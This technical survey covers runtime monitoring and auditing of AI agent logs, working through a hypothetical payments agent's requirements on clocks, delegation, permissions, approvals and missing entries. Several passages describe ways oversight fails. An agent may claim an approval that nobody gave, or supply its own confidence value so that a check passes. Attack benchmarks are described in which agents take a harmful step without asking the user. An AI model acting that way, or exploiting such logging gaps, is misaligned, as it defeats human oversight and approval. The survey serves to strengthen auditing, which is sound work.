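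Two writers with ten entries each can produce a log with 184,756 possible orderings, but a monitor rarely has to check each one. For Requirement A, a finished run complies in every ordering exactly when each payment has a matching approval that the partial order places before it. If a payment has no such approval, some ordering puts only the events that must precede the payment ahead of it, so the payment happens before any matching approval.

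A log can be enough to establish that a violation occurred but not to identify which event caused it. Suppose one writer records pay(Acme, 500) and then approve(Brandt, 500), while another records pay(Brandt, 500) and then approve(Acme, 500). Either payment could have followed its approval, which the other writer recorded. But both sequences start with a payment, so the first event of the whole run was a payment without approval. Every ordering therefore violates Requirement A, whichever payment came first.

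### Fields that recover order

Several kinds of field can reduce the number of possible orderings.

| Field | What it recovers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number from each writer | The order of that writer's events, and whether an entry between two others is missing | The order of events from different writers |
| Parent link | That the linked event came first, even if another writer recorded it | The order of two events with the same parent |
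| Lamport clock | An order in which causes always come before their effects | Whether an event with a lower number really came first |
| Vector clock | Exactly which events could have influenced which others | The order of events that could not have influenced each other |
| Clock time with an error bound | The order of events whose intervals don't overlap, and elapsed time | The order of events close together |

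Sequence numbers also help in checking rules about events that must not happen. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu give the example of a rule that a customer who makes a transaction above $2,000 must make no other transaction for three days. Their monitor accepts messages in any order, so if it has received one transaction from day 0 and another from day 5, it can't yet establish that the customer complied, because a message about day 2 may still be on its way. If the two messages carry consecutive sequence numbers, nothing happened in between.

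A parent link is a field containing the identifier of the event that led to the current one. If the payment entry links to the answer to `request_approval`, the approval came first, even if the timestamps from the two clocks are in the opposite order. The link therefore shows whether Requirement A is met when an agent pays seconds after an approval, and it rules out the range around zero for Requirement B.

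Lamport clocks and vector clocks are logical clocks, which count events instead of measuring time. With a Lamport clock, each writer keeps a counter, raises it by one at every event, and sends the current value with every message. A writer that receives a higher value continues counting from there. If an approval influenced a payment, the approval has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove influence, since an approval numbered 7 and a payment numbered 9 may be unrelated. A vector clock keeps a separate counter for each writer, so comparing the vectors of two events shows whether messages could have carried information from one to the other. The vectors get longer as the number of writers grows.

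If no message could have carried the approval to the agent before it paid, a vector clock doesn't show whether the approval or the payment came first, and the check of Requirement A may be inconclusive. But in that case the agent paid without knowing about the approval, which a company would probably want to prohibit anyway. The company could instead require that the approval reach the agent before the payment starts. A vector clock or a complete set of parent links would always show whether that requirement was met.

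### Which requirements depend on order

Entries can also arrive in the wrong order. Ferguson and colleagues define this kind of noise as repeated swaps of neighbouring entries, and ask which requirements are immune to it. A rule that no payment exceeds 10,000 euros and a limit of ten payments per run are both immune. None of the six requirements on the payments agent is immune, but only particular swaps affect them.

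| Requirement | Events whose swap can change the verdict |
|---|---|
| A and B | An approval and a payment with the same payee and amount |
| C | A payment and a withdrawal or restoration, or a withdrawal and a restoration |
| D | A failed payment and the notification about it |
| E | A request and an approval by the same person for the same payment |
| F | A lookup, its answer, and a payment to the account in that answer |

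Swapping two log entries can hide a real violation as well as produce a false one. If the agent paid Acme and someone approved the payment a second later, reversing the two entries makes the run look compliant.

Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, measured how often such false matches occur in network data. They used 757,932 internet packets recorded by 21 receivers, each with a clock that started at zero. One rule matches a packet with a certain header to any packet with another header in the four seconds before it. At each receiver, between 2.6% and 22.0% of the packets with the first header had a match, with a weighted average of 11.64%. Merging the recordings without aligning the clocks raised the figure to 91.59%, because a packet at one receiver could match a packet on another continent. Separating the recordings in time returned it to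 11.64%.

The study involves no agents, but merged agent logs could have the same problem. If each run's timestamps are measured from its own start, an approval in one run can appear to authorize a payment in another. A run identifier in each entry prevents this if the monitor uses it to match events.

Disorder affected some rules much more than others. When the researchers shifted the timestamps at random, the share of matches changed by up to 33.3 percentage points for one rule and by at most 0.5 points for three others. Two of those three check both conditions in the same packet, so order can't affect them. The third had a match in over 99% of cases, which left little room for change.

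Larger shifts didn't always cause more errors. In an artificial recording, every candidate event lay just outside its time window, so there were no true matches. Random shifts of about the length of the window created false matches for 24.8% of the targets, but very large shifts created almost none because they spread the events too far apart. Similarly, modest timing errors could make approvals slightly over 24 hours old look valid. The researchers suggest keeping trusted timestamps from the source and sorting events by them before checking any rule. This requires synchronized clocks and delays the verdict while the monitor waits for late entries.

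### When nothing happens

Suppose the company gives Requirement D a deadline of one hour, and a payment fails at 12:00. The log contains no notification, and its last entry is from 12:20. This log alone can't show that the agent missed the deadline, because it would look the same at 12:21 and at 15:00. In the definition Grosen and colleagues use, the verdict therefore depends on both the log and $t$, the latest time known to have been reached. The verdict changes from inconclusive to violated once $t$ passes 13:00, even though no new event has occurred.

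Their definition also requires that time eventually pass every limit. Without this condition, a continuation could contain infinitely many events between 12:20 and 13:00 and never reach the deadline. A monitor that allowed such continuations could wrongly treat some violations as undecided.

A monitor that runs alongside the agent can read $t$ from its own clock. An auditor who opens the log a week later knows that the hour has passed, but not whether the log covers all of it, because the software may have stopped recording at 12:20. Periodic entries containing only a time and a sequence number let the auditor check this. If the component that records notifications adds such an entry at 13:01, its sequence numbers have no gaps, and it recorded no notification within the hour, then the agent missed the deadline.

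Periodic entries also let a live monitor stop waiting for other writers. Suppose the payment software stamps a payment 12:00, and the monitor has no matching approval, which may still be on its way from the approval server. Henry and colleagues assume that no messages get lost and that each component's messages arrive in the order it sent them. If each clock may be off by up to three minutes, the monitor can then report a violation once it receives an entry from the approval server stamped later than 12:06, because any approval it receives after that must have happened after the payment. If the approval server has nothing to report, that entry never comes, so Henry and colleagues suggest that components send empty events after a long silence.

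The interval between periodic entries determines how late the monitor can detect a missed deadline. One entry a minute adds 1,440 entries per writer per day. The software could instead set a timer when a payment fails and write a single entry when the hour is up. This adds fewer entries, but it suits only deadlines the developer knew about in advance. If the company later shortens the deadline to 30 minutes, the old logs may lack the entries needed to check whether the agent met the new deadline.

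## Recording identities, approvals and permission changes

Requirement E depends on who requested a payment and who approved it. Requirement C depends on whether the agent had permission to pay at that moment. An auditor can't check either from tool calls, responses and times alone.

### Which identities a requirement can mention

"Who did it" can refer to at least six things in an agent system.

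| Identity | A requirement that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Only a model version that the company has tested makes payments |
| Agent instance | An instance that an operator has shut down makes no further payments |
| Session or run | An approval counts only for payments in the same run |
| Person the agent acts for | The agent never pays an account belonging to the person it acts for |
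| Approver | The approver is not the person who requested the payment (Requirement E) |
| Delegating agent | A sub-agent pays only for tasks that the main agent gave it |

A log needs only the identities that its requirements mention. To check Requirement E, the log must identify the requester and the approver, but not the model version. Checking whether a company deployed the agent it had documented requires more than the model version. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would also compare the versions of the tool schemas and of controls such as the approval gate, because a company can change how approvals work without changing the model.

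An identifier is useful only if it always refers to the same thing. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working document on internet standards, give each agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of that identity. A credential ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. They advise against using static API keys as credentials because they convey no identity. If three agents share a key, a log that records only the key can't show which one acted. A related draft hosted by the IETF (2026), which develops these standards, forbids reassigning an identifier. If a platform gave a retired agent's identifier to a new agent, a monitor would apply the old agent's approvals and withdrawals to the new one.

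Checking requirement E means comparing people, but most logs record accounts. Dana may have both an ordinary account and an administrator's account, so two different account names don't prove that two people were involved. The auditor also needs the company's record of who owns each account. If the approval came from a `finance-team` account that five people share, the check is inconclusive whenever the requester is one of the five.

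### A sub-agent that pays from a shared account

Suppose Dana and Erik each ask the main agent to pay Acme 500 euros, for two different invoices. The main agent starts a sub-agent for each request. Each sub-agent has its own session, and both use the service account `svc-pay`. The log contains these entries.

| Session | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | dana | Asks the agent to pay Acme 500 |
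| 102 | erik | Asks the agent to pay Acme 500 |
| 103 | svc-pay | Requests approval for payment 17, Acme 500 |
| none | dana | Approves payment 17 |
| 103 | svc-pay | Makes payment 17 |

If session 103 belongs to the sub-agent handling Dana's request, Dana approved her own payment and the run violates Requirement E. If it belongs to the one handling Erik's request, Dana approved a colleague's payment and the run complies. Both runs leave the same log, so the verdict is inconclusive.

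The log doesn't record which session started session 103. The formula for Requirement E uses $\mathit{request}(v,x)$, where $x$ is payment 17, but the first two entries can't contain that number because payment 17 didn't exist yet. To find the requester, the monitor has to trace payment 17 to session 103, then to the session that started it, and then to a person. One more entry, recording that session 101 started session 103, would let the monitor do this and report a violation as soon as Dana approved the payment. More detail about `svc-pay` would not help, because both sub-agents use it.

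For some approvals, the auditor can check the requirement without this link. If Farah, who requested nothing, approves payment 17, the run complies regardless of who requested the payment. If the other sub-agent asks for approval of payment 18 and Dana approves both payments, she must have requested one of them herself, so the run violates Requirement E, although the auditor can't tell which approval was improper.

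Recording the whole chain also shows a weakness in the requirement. Suppose the main agent, acting for Dana, approves the sub-agent's payment. The approver is then the main agent and the requester is Dana, so the run satisfies the formula even though no second person was involved. A company that wants two people involved should compare the people at the ends of the two chains, or accept approvals only from people who have signed in.

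### Delegation chains

In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) study this problem for logs in general. They define a delegation as the authority that a user or service gives an agent, which can outlast any one session. In their example, one agent works under two delegations at once and performs six actions in Drive, Slack and Confluence. The log assigns each action to one of two traces, which are groups of causally connected steps. The log would be the same whether each delegation corresponded to one trace or one delegation covered everything in Drive and the other covered everything else.

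They prove that standard logs don't, in general, determine which action belongs to which delegation. The proof assumes that no recorded field encodes the delegation and that any assignment of actions to delegations is possible, and these assumptions already contain most of the result. If an agent worked under only one delegation at a time, and the log recorded when each began and ended, the times of the actions would be enough to match them to delegations. Checking Requirement E also doesn't always require matching every action to its delegation, as the case of Farah shows. But the assumptions hold in many existing systems, where agents work on several tasks at once through shared accounts.

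A session identifier doesn't solve the problem. Mishra and Sharad point out that sub-agents open their own sessions, retries can open more sessions for the same delegation, and a flat identifier can't show which delegation led to another. They propose giving each delegation an identifier and recording its parent, so that an auditor can collect everything done under Dana's original request, including the work of sub-agents.

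The identifier must come from a gateway that has authenticated the user, and nobody may reuse it. Otherwise a compromised component could attribute its actions to a harmless delegation. When the gateway doesn't know the delegation, it writes "unbound/unknown", because an empty field could mean either that nobody delegated the task or that the information was lost. For the payments agent, an unbound payment usually makes Requirement E inconclusive, and a monitor must not count it as compliant.

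Mishra and Sharad also measured how well an auditor could guess the delegations from ordinary logs, using mostly synthetic data. Grouping actions by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when they retried often. With sub-agents it recovered 100%, but only because the simulation put each delegation in a single connected trace. Grouping by time recovered a median of 100% in all three settings, but this measure doesn't penalize a group for including other people's actions. The explicit identifier, by construction, recovers every action that passes through the gateway. These results illustrate how guesses fail under conditions chosen to be difficult, but don't show how often they fail in practice.

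### Separating interleaved runs

When several runs write to one log, the monitor has to separate them before it can check a requirement on each. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proposes either adding a scope identifier to each entry or using a separate monitor for each task, so that an approval for one task is not counted as approval for another.

Suppose the shared log contains approve(Acme, 500), pay(Acme, 500), pay(Acme, 500), in that order. The approval and the last payment belong to run 1, and the first payment belongs to run 2. Run 2 violates Requirement A because nobody approved its payment. If the monitor treats the three entries as one run, it finds no violation, since one approval can cover two identical payments.

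Splitting one run in two causes the opposite error. If the monitor separates entries by session, it may put the approval in the main agent's part and the payment in the sub-agent's part, and then report an unapproved payment even though the run complied. The effect of separating entries wrongly depends on the requirement being checked.

| Requirement | Merging two runs | Splitting one run |
|---|---|---|
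| A, B and F | Can hide a violation | Can produce a false one |
| C | Can do either | Can do either |
| D | Can hide a violation | Can produce a false one |
| E | Can produce a false violation | Can hide a real one |

Requirements A, B, D and F need some other event to have occurred, so losing that event makes a run look less compliant than it was. Requirement E forbids a combination of events, so losing the request makes a run look more compliant. Under requirement C, a run can look more or less compliant than it was because the monitor may lose a withdrawal or a restoration. If payment numbers are unique across the company, merging runs does not affect D or E.

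Different requirements on the same run can also need log entries to be grouped differently. When an administrator withdraws a permission, the change applies to every run of the agent, and its log entry usually has no run identifier. A monitor that reads only the entries labeled with its own run would skip the withdrawal and miss a violation of Requirement C. Monitors should therefore select approvals by run and permission changes by agent.

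Restarting a monitor effectively splits a run. Some monitors stay in a violation state after seeing a forbidden request and reject every later request, including legitimate ones. Resetting such a monitor after each blocked call prevents this, but Ferrando warns that it can erase approvals and withdrawals that still matter. Suppose the administrator withdraws permission at 10:00, the monitor blocks a payment at 10:05 and resets, and the agent tries again at 10:06. The monitor no longer has a record of the withdrawal, so it allows the payment. A better design keeps the history and checks each new call against it.

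### Permission as a state

An approval permits one particular action. The permission to pay is a state that lasts until something changes it, so the monitor has to work out its current value from earlier events. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the agent has the permission after event $i$, and 0 if it does not. Then

$$s_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if event } i \text{ grants or restores the permission,}\\ 0 & \text{if event } i \text{ withdraws it or marks its expiry,}\\ s_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

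A payment at position $i$ is allowed if $s_{i-1}=1$. To compute $s_{i-1}$, the monitor needs the starting value $s_0$ and every change. The running example so far uses $s_0=1$ in every run, which won't always be true in practice.

Suppose the administrator withdraws the permission at 08:40. The payment service restarts at 09:00, opens a new log, and makes a payment at 09:05. The new log contains no withdrawal, so a monitor that evaluates the formula for Requirement C on it reports no violation, even though the permission had been withdrawn when the payment was made. The log is inconclusive, because it is consistent with runs in which the permission was in force at 09:00 and with runs in which it was not.

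A snapshot of the permissions at the start of the log lets the monitor decide whether the requirement was met. If the snapshot shows that the agent had no permission at 09:00, the monitor can treat the missing permission as a withdrawal at the first position, without changing the formula.

A later entry might also show whether the 09:05 payment was a violation. If the log shows that the administrator restored the permission at 09:30, and the system allows this only for a withdrawn permission, then a withdrawal must have been in force just before 09:30. The log contains no withdrawal after 09:00, so the permission must have been withdrawn earlier, and the payment was a violation. This works only if the log contains every change since 09:00, and the administrator may never restore the permission.

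A designer might try to avoid the snapshot by requiring evidence of permission instead of an absence of withdrawals:

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{pay} \to (\neg\mathit{withdraw}\;\mathsf{S}\;\mathit{grant})).$$

The revised formula requires each payment to follow a grant that has not since been withdrawn. If the log starts after the grant, a monitor that treats the log as complete reports a false violation. The original formula instead misses violations in such logs. False alarms may be the safer error for a monitor that blocks payments, but an auditor needs the snapshot with either formula.

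Permission can also end without anyone acting. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent credential to have an expiry time and describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. An administrator can then end a permission by not renewing it, so the log may never contain a withdrawal. If every grant lasts an hour, replacing $\mathsf{S}$ with $\mathsf{S}_{[0,1h]}$ in the formula above covers expiry. If lifetimes vary, each grant entry needs its own expiry time, or the software must log when each grant expires. Grants also need identifiers if an agent can hold two at once, because withdrawing one leaves the other in force.

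Few systems store the permission to pay as a single yes or no. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a runtime for local agents, allows each proposed call, denies it, or asks the user. The decision depends on built-in safety checks, restrictions for the current run, the company's own rules, defaults for each tool, and one of four modes, such as "read-only" or "full-access". Switching from "full-access" to "read-only" would remove the permission to pay even though no event called a withdrawal occurs. The mapping from log entries to $\mathit{withdraw}$ therefore has to include changes to the mode and the rules, and the snapshot has to record the mode and the rules.

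Agentao stores the active permissions with each session, and a user can pause a session and resume it later. If a session is paused on Friday and a permission is withdrawn on Saturday, the stored permissions could be out of date when the session resumes on Monday. The permission snapshot at the restart should therefore come from the system that manages permissions, not from the stored session.

Agentao also writes a permission decision before the start and end entries of each executed call. An auditor could check Requirement C from these decisions without reconstructing the state, but only if the software decided correctly and the decision was still valid when the call ran. In Agentao's published algorithm, the software decides on all the calls in one model output, asks the user about those that need confirmation, and then runs the permitted ones. If the user takes ten minutes to answer about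 one call, another call in the same batch may run on a ten-minute-old decision. If the log also records permission changes, an auditor can find out whether any permissions changed in those ten minutes.

### When a withdrawal takes effect

An administrator's order to withdraw a permission may take time to reach the server that enforces it. Suppose the administrator issues the withdrawal at 10:00, but the payment server accepts any unexpired token, and the agent's current token expires at 10:08. The verdict on Requirement C then depends on which of these counts as the time of withdrawal.

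| Payment | If the time of issue counts | If the time of effect counts |
|---|---|---|
| 09:58 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 10:04 | violated | satisfied |
| 10:10 | violated | violated |

Counting from 10:00, when the administrator withdrew permission, tests whether the system as a whole complied with the withdrawal. Counting from 10:08, when the token expired, tests whether the payment server rejected expired tokens, so a payment at 10:10 would show a fault in the server. A company that withdraws permission because it suspects an attack will care about the payment at 10:04, even though no component malfunctioned. It should count from the time the withdrawal was issued, accept that some violations are not the agent's fault, and shorten the tokens' lifetime if there are too many.

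The log should therefore record both when the withdrawal of permission was issued and when it took effect. Suppose the log has only the time of issue, 10:00, and the auditor knows that no token lasts longer than ten minutes. A payment after 10:10 then violates both versions of the requirement. A payment between 10:00 and 10:10 violates the version based on issue, but the auditor can't tell whether it violates the version based on effect. The time of effect can also differ between servers, so each server should record when it stopped accepting the agent's calls. These problems didn't arise in the earlier example with ten-minute tokens, which assumed that the administrator can't withdraw the permission until the current token expires.

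### Confirmations and grants

An entry that looks like an approval may be weak evidence that anyone approved anything.

| Evidence in the log | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's statement that the user approved | The model produced this text | Whether anyone approved |
| A confirmation in the agent's interface | The agent's software recorded a click under the user's account | Whether the entry is correct and the user was entitled to approve |
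| A grant to use `send_payment` | An authorization server permitted payments | Which payee and amount |
| A grant a person approved for one payee and amount | A signed-in person permitted this payment | What that person understood |

Ferrando states that a model's claim of approval is not evidence of approval. Such a claim can also enter the log indirectly. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a customer-service agent is allowed to send a reply if the call's confidence value is at least 0.9, and the model supplies that value as an argument. The log would then contain a genuine "allow" decision based on a number the model wrote.

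An IETF working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. That version, as Zhao quotes it, states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions as grants.

Zhao works through the difference in a constructed case, for which nobody ran an agent. A firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email", which is too vague to check. The chapter replaces it with a narrower claim about one month, March 2026, and one policy. For each external email with an attachment, a signed-in person must first have approved a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. With $r$ for the recipient and $h$ for the hash, the core of the policy is

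$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall r,h.\,(\mathit{send}(r,h) \to \mathsf{P}\,\mathit{grant}(r,h)),$$

which has the same form as Requirement A. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log. The case then goes through five states of the evidence, labeled A to E (unrelated to the requirements here).

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but not what it sent in March or whether anyone used the approval step, so the evidence for the claim is inconclusive.

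State B adds the logs for email tx-19. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that the user had approved grant g-5531 for this recipient and attachment. The agent's entry, stamped 10:02:14, refers to that grant, and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching recipient and hash. This email complied, and the reference to g-5531 shows that the approval came first even if the clocks were a few seconds apart, provided the agent could not have known the number before the server issued it.

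In State C, the agent sent tx-23 to a press address after a confirmation in its chat interface. The agent's entry contains the user's account and the time of the confirmation but no grant. The authorization server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant that covers the email, so tx-23 violated the policy, which is enough to refute the claim about March. If the policy had accepted confirmations in the interface, an auditor who trusted the agent's software to record them correctly would have found that tx-23 complied. The user may still have wanted to send the email, even though no grant covered it.

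In state D, the agent's entry for tx-31 contains no grant and no identifier linking it to the other logs, and the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is inconclusive. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log separately from the verdict, as a record-keeping failure.

In State E, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The server has no grant for the fourth. The policy covers only emails the agent sent, and a person may have sent this one from the same account, so the apparent violation is inconclusive until another record, such as a client identifier at the gateway, identifies the sender. The payments example has a similar gap, because the shared account `svc-pay` doesn't identify the request behind a payment.

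Without tx-23, the claim about March would have stayed inconclusive until the auditor matched every email in the gateway's log to a grant. Zhao also proves, more generally, that no reliable rule can conclude that the policy was satisfied if the independent records don't show that a person approved an action with its particular arguments, because the same records would fit a run in which nobody approved it. The proof assumes that the independent writers record events accurately and that the agent's team can't alter their logs.

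One approval can cover several emails even when grants are bound to exact arguments. A grant in Zhao's policy may list several documents for one recipient. The payments company could also let an approver accept three invoices from Acme at once, if the grant lists each amount. Approving every action separately may lead people to approve without reading, and nobody could detect this from a log.

### Giving someone a turn to approve

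A log can have a well-designed approval field that is always empty. Kekatos and colleagues counted the recorded runs in which an approval came before the call that changed something.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the change | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

For STAC, the change is the harmful last step of the attack. The number of approvals found depended heavily on the search method, though the number that came before that step varied little. A search of tool names found approvals in 6 of the 483 chains, a loose keyword search of the users' messages found possible approvals in 70, and a stricter search found 39. Only three came before the harmful step, and an approval at any other point can't authorize it. STAC's attacks work by taking that step without going back to the user.

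Each approval counted in τ-bench is a reply to an agent message with no tool call, which suggests that the user was responding to a proposal rather than giving a new instruction. Between 46.5% and 65.4% of runs had such an approval in each combination of the two domains and two models, so no single combination accounts for the result.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the attack benchmarks lack approvals mainly because of how they structure the interaction. An `approval_id` field is useful only if someone can respond after the agent proposes an action and before the agent takes it. In AgentDojo, the only user message comes before the agent starts, so the field would be empty in every run.

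A turn to speak doesn't guarantee an approval either. About 89% of the τ-bench runs contain a call that changes something and so needs approval, and the search found a prior approval in only about 59% of those runs. Some agents may have skipped the confirmation, and some users may have agreed in words the search didn't recognize. An answer such as "yes, go ahead" also contains no payee or amount. To check a rule like Requirement A, the monitor would have to get these from the agent's proposal, so the log must keep the proposal and link the answer to it.

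To test the separation between requester and approver in requirement E, a benchmark would need a second person who takes part in the conversation. In τ-bench, the only person in the conversation is the customer who wants the change, so the same person typically requests and approves it.

Some deployed agents have nobody to ask. In another example from Jin and colleagues, a scheduler starts an agent at a fixed time to write a daily digest, and the company has to decide in advance what the agent may do. The payments agent could work this way too, if a person approved a batch of invoices the evening before. That approval might not appear in the run's log, so the log would need a copy of it or a reference to it, as it does for other permissions that predate the run.

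## Missing entries, run boundaries and who writes the log

Suppose the log of a finished run contains pay(Acme, 500) but no approval. Either nobody approved the payment, or somebody did and the approval wasn't logged. The run violates Requirement A only if nobody approved the payment. An auditor therefore can't report a violation without knowing that the log contains every approval made before the payment.

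To report that a run satisfies Requirement A, the auditor instead has to know that the log contains every payment. Suppose the log contains only approve(Acme, 500) followed by pay(Acme, 500). A missing approval would make no difference, because the one recorded payment already has its approval. But the agent may also have paid Brandt without approval, in a payment that was never logged.

### Which entries each verdict depends on

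Which event types the log must record in full depends on whether a missing event could change the verdict. If a missing event could make a seemingly violating run comply, the log must contain all events of that type before a monitor reports a violation. If it could make a seemingly compliant run violate the requirement, the log must contain all of them before a monitor reports compliance.

| Requirement | Must be complete to report "violated" | Must be complete to report "satisfied" |
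|---|---|---|
| A | Approvals before the payment | Payments |
| B | Approvals in the 24 hours before the payment | Payments |
| C | Restorations between the withdrawal and the payment | Payments and withdrawals |
| D | Notifications from the failure to the end of the run | Failed payments |
| E | Nothing | Approvals and requests |
| F | Lookups and their answers before the payment | Payments |

The table assumes that the existing entries are true and in order, and that they have the fields the requirement uses. Some runs can be checked with less, such as a run known to contain no payments.

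Requirement E is unusual because two recorded events are enough to prove a violation. If the log shows that Dana requested and then approved payment 17, no missing entry can change the verdict. Under other rules, the log must record every event of one type before a checker can conclude either that a run complied or that it didn't. For example, if a company wants exactly one notification per failed payment, an unrecorded notification could mean that a run with none in the log complied, or that a run with one in the log sent too many.

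### Entries that reveal a gap

A gap in a writer's sequence numbers shows that an entry is missing, but not whether it was an approval or an inbox read. Keeping a separate counter for each event type identifies the type of the missing entry. If the approval counter jumps from 11 to 13 and the payment counter has no gaps, the log is missing one approval and no payments.

Sequence numbers don't show whether entries are missing from the start or end of a log. A log that ends at entry 43 looks the same whether or not there was an entry 44. An end marker that contains the last entry's number makes a loss at the end detectable, and a start marker shows that no entries came before the first one.

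A counter cannot reveal an event that never reached the component that assigns the numbers. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) lists what each recording mechanism does not establish, and notes that for logging in general, an entry supports the claim that an event passed through the logger, but not that every relevant event did.

Paired entries reveal some of the remaining gaps. For Agentao, the agent runtime described earlier, Jin and colleagues state a rule about every executed call $p$:

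$$\forall p \in T_{\text{exec}}\;\;\exists\, e_d, e_s, e_t \in \tau:\quad e_d \prec e_s \prec e_t.$$

For each executed call, the log must contain a permission decision, then a start entry, then an entry recording completion or failure. For a denied or cancelled call, it must contain a decision and a "cancelled" outcome. If the software follows these rules, an incomplete group of entries is informative.

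| Entries for payment 17 | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Decision, start, end | The call ran and ended |
| Decision, start | The process crashed during the call, or the end entry got lost |
| Decision only | The process stopped before the call, or the later entries got lost |
| Start, end | The decision entry got lost, or the software skipped the permission check |
| None | The agent never made the call, or all the entries are missing |

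The second and third rows can be told apart only if the software writes the start entry before it makes the call. In the published algorithm, which summarizes Agentao's main loop, the software adds the start and end entries together after running all the permitted calls. A crash during a payment would then leave only the decision in the log, as if the payment had never started. The algorithm also answers a malformed call with an error message before it reaches the permission decision. The malformed call therefore gets no entry, although Jin and colleagues say that every attempted call should have a decision.

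In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, which they ran unmodified. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several calls in one reply, or a call with an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the software rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the saved records looked complete.

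The refused calls never ran, so these gaps wouldn't affect the payments agent's verdict on Requirement A. The gaps would affect a rule against even attempting certain payments, because a company that counted forbidden attempts from such records would find too few.

### A crash before the notification

Requirement D depends on when the run ends. Suppose payment 17 fails, and the log stops there with no notification and no end marker.

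| What happened | Requirement D |
|---|---|
| The run is still going | Inconclusive |
| The process crashed before it notified the user | Violated |
| The process notified the user, then crashed before writing the entry | Satisfied |
| Recording stopped and the agent carried on | Depends on what it did next |

A crashed process can't write its own end marker, so another component has to do it. For example, a supervisor program could start the agent's process and record when it exits. The supervisor's entry rules out the first and last rows, but not the other two.

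Whether those two can be told apart depends on whether the software writes the notification entry before or after it sends the message. If it writes the entry first, a missing entry means the user got no message, and the run violates Requirement D. But a crash between the two steps would leave an entry for a message that was never sent, and the monitor would wrongly report "satisfied". If the software writes the entry after sending, the message may have gone out without an entry. Writing one entry before and one after avoids both errors. If the log contains only the earlier entry, the check is inconclusive until someone looks at the message server's records.

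The company must also decide whether a crash ends a run. If the software restarts, resumes the task and notifies the user ten minutes later, the agent complied only if the restarted process continued the same run. The new process's start marker should therefore identify the run it resumes, if any.

If the log already shows a violation of one of the other five requirements, a crash can't undo it. A verdict of "satisfied" becomes doubtful, because the agent may have made an unlogged payment just before the crash. For Requirement E, the missing entry could be an approval or a request.

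### Checking part of a requirement now

Missing records sometimes turn up later, for instance when another server delivers its log. Garg and colleagues designed an algorithm for this situation. It checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns a residual policy containing the conditions that can't be checked yet.

The algorithm replaces each statement that the log shows to be true or false with that value, and keeps each unknown statement. If a condition applies to every payment, the algorithm writes a separate condition for each payment in the log and keeps the original condition for any payments not in the log yet. The algorithm terminates even though there are infinitely many possible payees and amounts, because it considers only the finitely many payments in the log.

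Suppose the payments agent's log contains these entries, with times in minutes, and the approval server's records from after minute 5 have not arrived.

| Minute | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 | approve(Acme, 500) |
| 3 | pay(Acme, 500) |
| 7 | pay(Brandt, 300) |

Applied to Requirement A, one iteration goes as follows.

1. The algorithm finds two payments and writes a condition for each: an approval of 500 for Acme by minute 3, and an approval of 300 for Brandt by minute 7.
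2. The approval at minute 2 makes the condition for Acme true, so it drops out.
3. The log shows no approval for Brandt up to minute 5, and the rest is unknown, so this condition stays.
4. The algorithm adds Requirement A for all other payments, written here as $A_{\text{rest}}$.

Slightly simplified, the residual policy is

$$\exists t\,\bigl(5 < t \le 7 \,\wedge\, \mathit{approve}(\text{Brandt}, 300, t)\bigr)\;\wedge\;A_{\text{rest}}.$$

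If the missing records arrive and contain an approval for Brandt at minute 6, only $A_{\text{rest}}$ is left. If they arrive complete and contain no such approval, the condition is false and the run violates Requirement A. If the server has permanently lost them, the condition remains and identifies which records would have settled the question. $A_{\text{rest}}$ becomes true once the auditor knows that the log contains every payment.

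Garg and colleagues prove that the residual policy has the same truth value as the original policy on every later extension of the log, so the auditor never has to repeat a finished check. They also prove that, of the statements about entries examined so far, the residual policy contains only those whose truth is unknown. For logs that are complete up to some moment, the method detects that the policy is violated or satisfied as early as possible, provided a finite log can show it.

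In their example, a hospital must answer a patient's request for her records at the earliest feasible time and within 30 days. The patient asks at time 3, and an employee replies at time 11. The algorithm leaves a person to decide whether the reply contained her medical record, and whether it had been infeasible to reply at time 3 and at time 7, the two earlier moments in the log. The residual policy also keeps a condition for any other moments between the request and the reply that the log may have missed.

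The algorithm doesn't find gaps by itself, so somebody has to label the approvals after minute 5 as unknown. Sequence numbers and markers provide the evidence for these labels. If the software loads the log as complete, it treats those approvals as false and reports a violation that may not have happened.

### Verdicts that survive lost entries

Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, consider entries that can never be recovered. They describe a requirement as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, where one state means that a violation has occurred. When entries are missing, their monitor tracks every state the system could be in and reports a violation only if the violation state is the only one possible. They construct the monitor to raise no false alarms and, within that constraint,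 to miss as few violations as possible.

Their example is a program that goes through a list item by item and must not fetch another item after updating the list. Suppose the log reads create, two lost entries, update, fetch. The lost entries could be any combination of updates and fetches, but the recorded update and fetch still show a violation. If the lost entries include every update, the monitor can't detect a violation.

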